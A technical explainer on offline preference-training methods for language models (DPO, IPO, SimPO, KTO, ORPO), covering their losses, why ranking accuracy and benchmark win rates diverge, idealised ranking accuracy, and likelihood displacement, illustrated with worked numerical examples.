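# Evaluating offline preference methods: ranking accuracy and benchmark performance

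## Offline preference methods and the two ways they are measured

Offline preference methods train a language model on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. Each example holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, and training shifts the model towards the better answers. The model generates no new answers during training. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO followed within about a year, each with its own loss (the formula whose value training minimizes).

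Researchers measure the results of offline preference methods in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the share of existing answer pairs for which the trained model gives the better answer at least as high a likelihood as the worse one. For benchmark performance, the model writes its own answers and a judge, usually another language model, assesses them. A method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, mostly because of the loss it uses.

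### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. An answer's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so researchers use their logarithms. An answer with a log-likelihood of −50 is more likely than one at −60.

Training a model to predict text does not by itself teach it to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about John McCain, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Lambert divides this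 further training, called post-training, into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Offline preference methods belong to the preference stage. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose 405B version came out in January 2025, went through a DPO stage. Anyone who builds a model this way has to choose a loss and find out whether it worked.

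The developer first collects prompts with good answers and uses supervised fine-tuning to raise the probability the model gives each token in those answers. DPO starts preference training from this fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference model, which the loss compares with the model being trained. When no suitable fine-tuned model existed, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers in the preference data.

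Fine-tuning a model on only the better answers can also make the worse answers more likely. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a small model, OPT-350M, on the better answers from a dialogue dataset and tracking the likelihood of both the better and the worse answers. Both rose together, and some of the worse answers ended up more likely than the better ones. The fine-tuning loss penalises low probability for the tokens in the better answer but has no term for the worse one, so the model learned general features of dialogue that good and bad answers largely share.

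### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). The label records which answer was preferred but not by how much, so a brilliant answer paired with a terrible one looks the same in the data as a near tie.

To train on such labels, DPO needs an assumption about where they come from, and it borrows one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

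$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The model cannot represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences do contain such cycles, but most of the field accepts the model as a convenient simplification.

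### The DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model to score answers in agreement with the preference labels, then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. A penalty with strength $\beta$ discouraged the language model from drifting away from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues started from a known fact about that recipe: its best possible outcome has a closed formula. The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

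$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. The term $\Delta(y)$, called the log-ratio, compares the two models' log-likelihoods of the same answer. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

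$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. A log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta$ gives the answer's implicit reward. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

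Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-likelihood of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training moves them to −57 and −53. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are +0.3 and −0.3, and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.44. The implicit rewards now rank the pair correctly, but the model is still about 55 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one, because −53 is higher than −57.

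In RLHF, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a high $\beta$ should keep the trained model close to it. The DPO loss does this through a weight on each pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that this weight shrinks the update as the implicit rewards separate, and they report that a version without it can make the model degenerate. In the same example, the log-ratios have to separate by more than 10 to reverse the order of −60 and −50. At $\beta = 0.1$, a separation of 10 is a reward lead of 1, where the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. At $\beta = 0.5$, it is a lead of 5, where the weight is below 0.01, so the pair almost stops affecting training before its order flips.

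### What IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO change

IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaces DPO's open-ended push with a target. Their complaint concerns preferences that look certain. If raters always prefer one answer, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap, and the ideal DPO model gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Certainty is also easy to come by in small samples: a preference that 80% of people share looks unanimous if the data record one or two votes. IPO therefore uses a squared loss on the same two log-ratios,

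$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

in which $\tau$ controls the strength of the tie to the reference model. The loss is zero when the gap between the log-ratios equals $1/(2\tau)$, and it rises again if training overshoots. The paper's support for this is theory plus small toy problems, so it makes a case for the diagnosis more than for the cure in real language models.

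SimPO drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that the DPO reward is the wrong quantity, since no reference model is around when the finished model writes. They score an answer by its average log-likelihood per token, which is closer to what guides generation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

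Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-likelihood. When Meng and colleagues removed this division, their model produced longer and worse text.

KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, the kind of feedback a thumbs-up button collects, rather than pairs of answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The loss pushes the implicit reward of good answers above a reference point and that of bad answers below it, with a separate weight for each kind. This point measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. In experiments on models from 1 to 30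 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even when its data came from splitting DPO's pairs into single answers.

ORPO folds preference training into fine-tuning, so it needs neither a separate first stage nor a reference model. Hong and colleagues keep the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer and add a term based on odds, where a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{1-p(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{1-p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

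The probability $p$ is again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. They report small values of $\lambda$ for their main models, between 0.1 and 0.25, and argue that a mild penalty on the rejected answer is enough when combined with fine-tuning.

Another difference between losses is less visible but may matter more than any of these. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, separate pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two answers' scores, from pointwise losses, which push each score separately. They class DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as pairwise, and lesser-known methods such as APO-Zero and NCA as pointwise. KTO is also pointwise by their definition.

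Lowering both answers' implicit rewards by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not the DPO loss. A pairwise loss can therefore keep improving while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Raheja and Pochhi list this among the known failures of preference training, under the name likelihood displacement. ORPO has some protection because its fine-tuning term helps keep the chosen answer likely.

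### Offline and online training, and the usual datasets

RLHF is usually an online method. Its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples new answers from the current model, scores them with a reward model, and updates the language model. If the model develops a flaw during training, the flaw appears in the next batch of samples, and the reward model can give those samples low scores. Offline training can't correct flaws this way because it uses only the answers already in the dataset. However, it is faster and more stable because it avoids sampling, which takes up much of the time in RLHF, and the reinforcement learning step, which is often unstable. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the answers of every model that training might arrive at, while online methods need coverage only for the best one.

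People confuse this distinction with the one between on-policy and off-policy learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning on-policy if the answers come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. Whether the dataset is fixed is a separate matter. Meng and colleagues provide a case in between. For part of their study, they had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. They did this once, before training, so the method is still offline, but the answers resemble what the model itself would write.

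The same few datasets turn up in most comparisons. For supervised fine-tuning the usual choice is UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with ChatGPT; the version that Gorbatovski and colleagues used has 207,865 records. For preferences there are three regulars:

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Varied instructions, including code, mathematics and creative writing | GPT-4 |
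| Anthropic HH-RLHF | About 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate replies | People |
| Reddit TL;DR | Forum posts with pairs of summaries | People |

What counts as "better" therefore varies by dataset. A model that fits UltraFeedback has learned to favor the responses GPT-4 rates highly, which may not be the ones its users would prefer.

### Scoring existing answers and judging new ones

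A researcher scores existing answers by taking preference pairs, ideally ones held out from training, running each answer through the model and comparing the likelihoods. The model generates no text and no judge is involved, so the test takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the same model. A variant compares implicit rewards instead of likelihoods. This choice can change the result, as in the invented pair above, which the model ranked correctly by implicit reward but incorrectly by likelihood.

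To evaluate newly generated answers, researchers prompt the model and have a judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer. Rafailov and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and human-written summaries as the reference answers. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%. Later work mostly relies on ready-made benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use the same method with a broader range of prompts. This measurement is closer to what users care about, but it also depends on the judge, the prompts and the text generation settings.

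The clearest sign that ranking accuracy and benchmark performance can diverge comes from the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the model gave the chosen answer a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of its training pairs, roughly what chance would produce. Yet DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1% for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and from 26.0% to 40.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

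Part of the explanation is that DPO and IPO reward movement away from the reference model, regardless of where the model ends up. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-likelihood, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. In the earlier example, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target shift is 5, so a perfectly trained model still favours the rejected answer by 5. The model may well write better answers than before, because a shift too small to reverse this pair can still change which of many other answers ranks highest.

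The opposite failure is also possible. Both answers in a pair may be texts that the model would almost never produce, particularly if another model wrote them, so their order has little bearing on what it does produce. A pairwise loss can put the pair in the right order by sharply lowering the probability of the rejected answer, while shifting the freed probability to something worse than either answer. The model would then pass the ranking test on that pair, and only reading its outputs would reveal the damage.

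## Computing ranking accuracy and reading a low score

Ranking accuracy depends on how a researcher scores the two answers in each pair. Researchers use three different scores, which often rank the same pair differently, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

### Three scores for the same answer

The raw log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, excluding the prompt's. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens in the answer gives the log-likelihood per token. The implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, measures only how much training has changed the answer's log-likelihood relative to the reference model.

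Take an invented pair. The chosen answer has 120 tokens, with a log-likelihood of −150 under the reference model and −144 after DPO training. The rejected answer has 60 tokens and goes from −90 to −96. Training has done what anyone would hope for here, since the better answer became more likely and the worse one less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ the scores are:

| Score | Chosen answer, before → after | Rejected answer, before → after | Order after training |
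|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −150 → −144 | −90 → −96 | Wrong by 48 |
| Log-likelihood per token | −1.25 → −1.20 | −1.50 → −1.60 | Right by 0.40 |
| Implicit reward | 0 → +0.6 | 0 → −0.6 | Right by 1.2 |

The raw score puts the rejected answer ahead by 48, which makes it roughly $10^{21}$ times as likely as the chosen one. The per-token score has the right order, but it had the right order before training too, so this isn't a result of DPO. The implicit reward measures only the change from training, so it would still be +0.6 and −0.6 if the chosen answer had started at −1,500 and risen by the same amount.

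Training logs usually report accuracy on the implicit reward. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library that runs DPO and similar methods, defines the logged figure "rewards/accuracies" as how often the chosen answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's. This is reward accuracy, which the test set RewardBench also measures. Every implicit reward is zero before the first update, so the log doesn't show how the starting model ranked its pairs. The logged figure can climb steadily while the order of the likelihoods barely changes.

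Meng and colleagues found that almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward were in the wrong order by log-likelihood per token. They also report that SimPO reaches a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, but the two accuracies measure different things. SimPO's reward is the per-token log-likelihood times a constant, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher per-token log-likelihood. DPO's accuracy is the share in which the preferred answer's log-likelihood rose more, or fell less, than the rejected answer's, relative to the reference model.

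Researchers disagree about which score matters most. In the founding study of the subject, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues prefer likelihood to implicit reward because users get samples from the trained model, not from the ratio of two models. They report both raw and per-token accuracy but have doubts about per-token accuracy, since there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Meng and colleagues, who built SimPO's loss on the average log-likelihood per token, point out that beam search (a procedure that keeps several candidate texts and extends the best) and multiple-choice tests already use this average to rank options.

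Under ordinary sampling, the raw likelihood is the probability of generating that exact answer. But the model in the example would write either answer word for word less than once in $10^{41}$ attempts. Users notice whether the model tends to write answers similar to the chosen one, and there are far more possible 120-token answers than 60-token ones. None of the three scores measures that tendency directly. The raw score has the clearest meaning, but length distorts it the most.

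### What open models score

Chen and colleagues computed ranking accuracy for a wide range of open models, some only pre-trained, some fine-tuned and some preference-trained. They drew 1,000 examples at random from each dataset, using the test split where one existed. Most of the state-of-the-art preference-trained models scored under 60%. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 models in their full results.

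| Dataset | Chance | Raw accuracy | Length-normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test split | 50% | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | 50% | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation split | 50% | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 50% | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |
| UltraFeedback, exact order of four answers | 4.2% | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% |

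Stanford Human Preferences consists of Reddit replies that the site's users voted on. AlpacaFarm's validation split has several human votes for every pair. Only the Synthetic Instruct dataset has high scores, and its answers come from models.

The UltraFeedback score looks very low mostly because of how Chen and colleagues counted correct rankings. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and they gave credit only when the model put all four in the same order as the labels. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds one time in 24. A model that swaps only two neighbouring answers gets five of the six pairs right but scores zero for the prompt. The 3.5% on UltraFeedback is therefore not comparable with a figure from a version of the dataset with two answers per prompt, where guessing gives 50%.

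The handling of ties also affects the score. Raters split evenly on some AlpacaFarm pairs, which the table excludes. In a second version, Chen and colleagues kept these pairs and counted the model as correct on them only if it gave both answers nearly the same likelihood. The raw score of Zephyr 7B DPO, an open chat model, dropped from 42% to 36%.

Comparing models before and after preference training shows that it barely changed how they rank existing answers. On AlpacaFarm, Zephyr went from 41.5% to 42.1% on the raw score after DPO, and from 54.5% to 54.3% on the length-normalised one. Tülu 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained 0.2 points on each. Even on UltraFeedback, the preference data in Zephyr's training recipe, the length-normalised exact-order score rose only from 2.7% to 3.5%. Preference training does change how these models write, as later benchmark scores confirm.

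Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how the training methods work, and say they do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality. A model could reach perfect ranking accuracy by learning to classify preference pairs and still write badly.

### How length lowers the raw score

Most of the raw accuracies above are below 50%, a pattern too consistent to be chance and probably caused by answer length. Every extra token lowers an answer's raw log-likelihood, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the chosen answer is usually the longer one, so the rejected answer tends to get the higher raw score.

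If so, a rule that always picks the shorter answer should score about the same as the models do. The results are consistent with this. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gets 46.0% on the HH-RLHF test pairs, and Llama 2 7B Chat gets 46.2%, even though the two differ enormously in how well they answer questions. A measure that gives such different models nearly the same score mostly reflects a property of the dataset. A researcher can easily check for this by scoring the shorter-answer rule on the same pairs.

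Dividing by length helps but introduces a bias towards long answers. Later tokens in a long answer are often easy to predict, which raises the average. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its log-likelihood per token on held-out data. It was 0.59 for a DPO model and 0.34 for a SimPO model (a value of 1 would mean that longer answers always had the higher average). Since the chosen answer tends to be longer, some of the 53% or 54% ranking accuracy that models reach on AlpacaFarm may come from this bias rather than from differences in quality. The implicit reward is less affected because the reference model's likelihood of the same answer cancels much of the effect of length.

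A fairer test would use pairs whose answers have similar lengths. On such pairs, raw and per-token scores give nearly the same rankings, and length biases neither score much.

### What a perfectly trained model would score

RLHF and DPO both keep the model close to its reference model, so even perfect training should leave some pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues calculate how many. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that training failed.

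Let $\alpha$ be the true share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lowest possible average DPO loss comes when the implicit rewards reproduce that share exactly:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w) - \beta\Delta(y_l)\big) = \alpha$$

Inverting the sigmoid gives $\beta\Delta(y_w) - \beta\Delta(y_l) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Writing out the two log-ratios and moving the reference model's terms to the other side leads to

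$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the perfectly trained model. The same formula holds for ideal RLHF. The perfect model has the right order when the right-hand side is positive, and the share of pairs for which this happens is the idealised ranking accuracy.

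In the invented pair, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is ten times the log-odds of the vote. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the term is about 14 and the perfect model still favours the rejected answer by 46. The perfect model favours the chosen answer only if the log-odds exceed 6, which requires more than 99.7% of raters to prefer that answer, and people almost never agree that strongly about two plausible answers.

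The formula also shows that the trained model in the example might already be perfect. Training has separated the two log-ratios by 12, which is exactly the right amount if 77% of raters prefer the chosen answer. In that case, further training on the pair would overshoot, even though the raw order is wrong and the pair counts as a failure on the ranking test.

Much depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, agreement among 65% of raters is enough to flip the same pair.

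To apply the formula to real data, Chen and colleagues needed several people's votes on each pair. Few datasets release these, but AlpacaFarm has four votes per pair. Because some models' developers had not disclosed the $\beta$ they used, Chen and colleagues computed the idealised accuracy for five values between 0.01 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. The table shows the medians.

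| Model | Raw accuracy | Idealised | Length-normalised accuracy | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The paper's main result is the alignment gap, the difference between actual and idealised accuracy, which ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The low actual accuracies are well supported, but there are several reasons to be more cautious about the idealised figures.

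The formula is undefined at $\alpha = 1$, so the study codes unanimous votes (four out of four) as roughly 99.9% agreement. But if each rater independently prefers the chosen answer with probability 0.8, all four will do so 41% of the time. Many pairs coded as near-certain may therefore have a true share closer to 80%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the coding shifts a pair with a true share of 80% by 69, when the correct shift is 14.

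The raw figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula at large $\beta$. When $\beta = 10$, even a unanimous vote shifts the difference between the two log-likelihoods by only 0.69, which changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of two. Hardly any two full-length answers are that close in raw likelihood, so the idealised accuracy should stay near the reference model's own score. That score is 41.9% for Tülu 2 7B, but the reported minimum for Tülu 2 DPO is 91%. The length-normalised figures have a different weakness, because the derivation fixes the difference between two *total* log-likelihoods, which does not determine which answer has the higher average.

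None of this eliminates the gap. Zephyr's official settings use $\beta = 0.01$, at which a three-to-one vote corresponds to a shift of 110, enough to flip most pairs. An ideal Zephyr would score far above 42%, though how far above is much less certain than the table suggests.

The formula also assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit every pair at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. The data contain 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third but only five of each other pair. DPO produces probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, making the best answer the least likely. The average reward is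 0.895, less than the 1.0 from choosing at random. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO makes the best answer the most likely, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

If the better answer is labeled "chosen" in all 60 comparisons of the lopsided dataset, the failed model has a ranking accuracy of 83%, because it correctly orders the one comparison that makes up most of the data. Real language models have billions of parameters, so the toy case exaggerates the problem, but those shared parameters also have to fit tens of thousands of pairs.

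### How low the loss must go to correct a pair

The DPO loss can fall a long way without correcting a single ranking. Chen and colleagues make this exact in their Theorem 4.1. Let $c$ be the reference model's error on a pair, the amount by which it favours the rejected answer:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Let $m$ be the amount by which the trained model favours the chosen answer, again as a difference of log-likelihoods. The separation between the two log-ratios is then $m + c$, and the DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m + c))$. The trained model ranks the pair rightly when $m$ is zero or more. Because the loss falls as $m$ grows, this happens exactly when

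$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the separation is zero and the loss is 0.693. For a pair with no initial error ($c = 0$), any loss at or below 0.693 is low enough for a correct ranking. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 10 requires a loss of 0.31, and an error of 30 requires 0.049. The invented pair has an error of 60 and requires about 0.0025. Its loss after training is 0.263, which would look like good progress on a training curve but is still well above the required loss.

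Progress is also slowest at the end, because DPO's weight on the pair shrinks as the separation grows. The weight is 0.23 at a separation of 12 and below 0.01 at 50, where the separation still has to grow by another 10.

Applying these thresholds to a real training curve requires knowing $\beta$, because the loss depends on $\beta$ and the separation only through their product (Kruzhilov, 2026, *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*). The invented pair with a separation of 12 has a loss of 0.263 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.635 at $\beta = 0.01$, with the same model and the same likelihoods. The loss threshold for correcting the pair also rises from 0.0025 to 0.44, although the required separation is still 60. Comparing loss values between runs with different $\beta$ therefore doesn't show which run has corrected more pairs. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss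 curves whose distance from the reference model differed several-fold.

Kruzhilov's experiments also qualify the idealised formula, in which a smaller $\beta$ always allows a larger shift. The gradient of the DPO loss contains $\beta$ as a factor, so at a fixed learning rate a small $\beta$ also makes the updates small. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and five random seeds. The model's divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token for $\beta = 0.002$ and fell to 0.54 at 0.01. At the smallest values, the model hardly moved. Optimisers that adapt their step size, such as AdamW, hide part of this effect, though he saw it with AdamW too when $\beta$ was very small. So a run with a tiny $\beta$ may have a near-perfect idealised accuracy and an actual accuracy close to that of its starting model.

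### Which pairs training corrects

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B and trained each with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds per model. They tuned the settings separately for each model and each stage of training. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five passes through the data and Llama for one. For a random sample of 1,000 training pairs, they recorded whether the reference model ranked the two responses correctly and whether the model in training did so at each step.

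In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss reached its lowest point. These were training pairs, so the model had already been trained on the correct rankings. While the loss fell, the implicit rewards moved apart, mostly on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Researchers normally stop training near the lowest validation loss, which most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached after one pass through the data. The other models and seeds showed the same general pattern.

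The paper's appendix includes a few of the hardest pairs. In one, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will look at a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph of further advice about VPNs, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model favours the short reply by 457.6. At the best checkpoint the pair's loss was 3.05, up from 0.693 at the start of training, so training had made the error larger. This isn't obviously a fault, since plenty of people would prefer the short reply. Chen and colleagues note that the easy pairs are much shorter than the hard ones and have less ambiguous labels.

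A small initial error does not guarantee that training will correct a pair's ranking either. Two pairs from the same appendix had initial errors of 0.26 and 0.28. One finished with a loss of 0.19, low enough to correct its ranking, while the other finished with a loss of 0.86 and remained misranked.

The obvious weakness of the experiment, which the authors acknowledge, is that every training run used HH-RLHF. They expect the result to carry over to other datasets because the theorem holds for any dataset. However, the number of pairs with a large initial error depends on the length differences, the quality of the labels and who wrote the answers. If the starting model wrote both answers and they have similar lengths, the initial errors should be smaller and a given amount of training should correct more of them. Another weakness is that the models are old by now.

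Later papers mostly build on the finding instead of repeating the count. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists the difficulty of correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known limits. DPO gives the most weight to wrongly ranked pairs, and if it can't correct them, that weight might do more good on other pairs. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on somewhat newer models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the labelled order, so badly ranked pairs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral. A version that put more weight on the wrongly ranked pairs did worse than DPO.

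This gives some support to the idea that wrongly ranked pairs are a poor use of effort, but it supports Chen and colleagues only indirectly. *FocalPO* defines "wrongly ranked" by the implicit reward, so the invented pair would count as correct there but incorrect in the earlier study. The two versions of the loss also differ in both strength and direction, since the one that emphasizes wrong pairs uses $\gamma = 1$.

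*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) leaves overly difficult pairs out of training. The resulting method, Selective DPO, had higher reward accuracy and larger reward margins on test examples than ordinary DPO. Reward accuracy is again computed from the implicit reward, so the raw rankings may not have improved. Together with *FocalPO*, this result makes a low ranking accuracy look less alarming. A model learns little from some of the pairs it gets wrong, and others have doubtful labels. Forcing such pairs into the labeled order could make the model worse.

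### When both answers become less likely

A model can also score well on ranking while the chosen answer's own probability falls, which is called likelihood displacement. Suppose training had instead moved the chosen answer in the invented pair from a log-probability of −150 to −156, and the rejected one from −90 to −108. The log-ratios would be −6 and −18, which are still 12 apart, so the DPO loss would still be 0.263. The pair's result on each of the three scores would also be unchanged. But the chosen answer would be 400 times less likely than under the reference model, whereas in the first version it was 400 times more likely.

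If the chosen and rejected answers instead end at log-likelihoods of −180 and −190, even the raw ranking is right. The pair counts as corrected in the ranking test, although the chosen answer has become about $10^{13}$ times less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers have fallen. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

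To find out where the probability goes, they used the simplest setting they could, in which each prompt was a statement to agree or disagree with and each answer was a single token. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with ten prompts for each combination of model and token pair. The probability of the preferred token fell in every case, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

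A language model picks each token by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a better match means a higher probability. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token responses, it pushes the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels. For example, if "No" is preferred to "Never", most of the shared idea of negation cancels, so what remains may have little to do with "No" and may even point towards "Yes".

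For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's text vectors at each position in the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point the same way. A higher score means that the two answers are more similar and, according to their analysis, that training lowers the chosen answer's probability more strongly. The analysis assumes that training can move each text vector freely, which is a big simplification. Even so, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, while other similarity measures did not.

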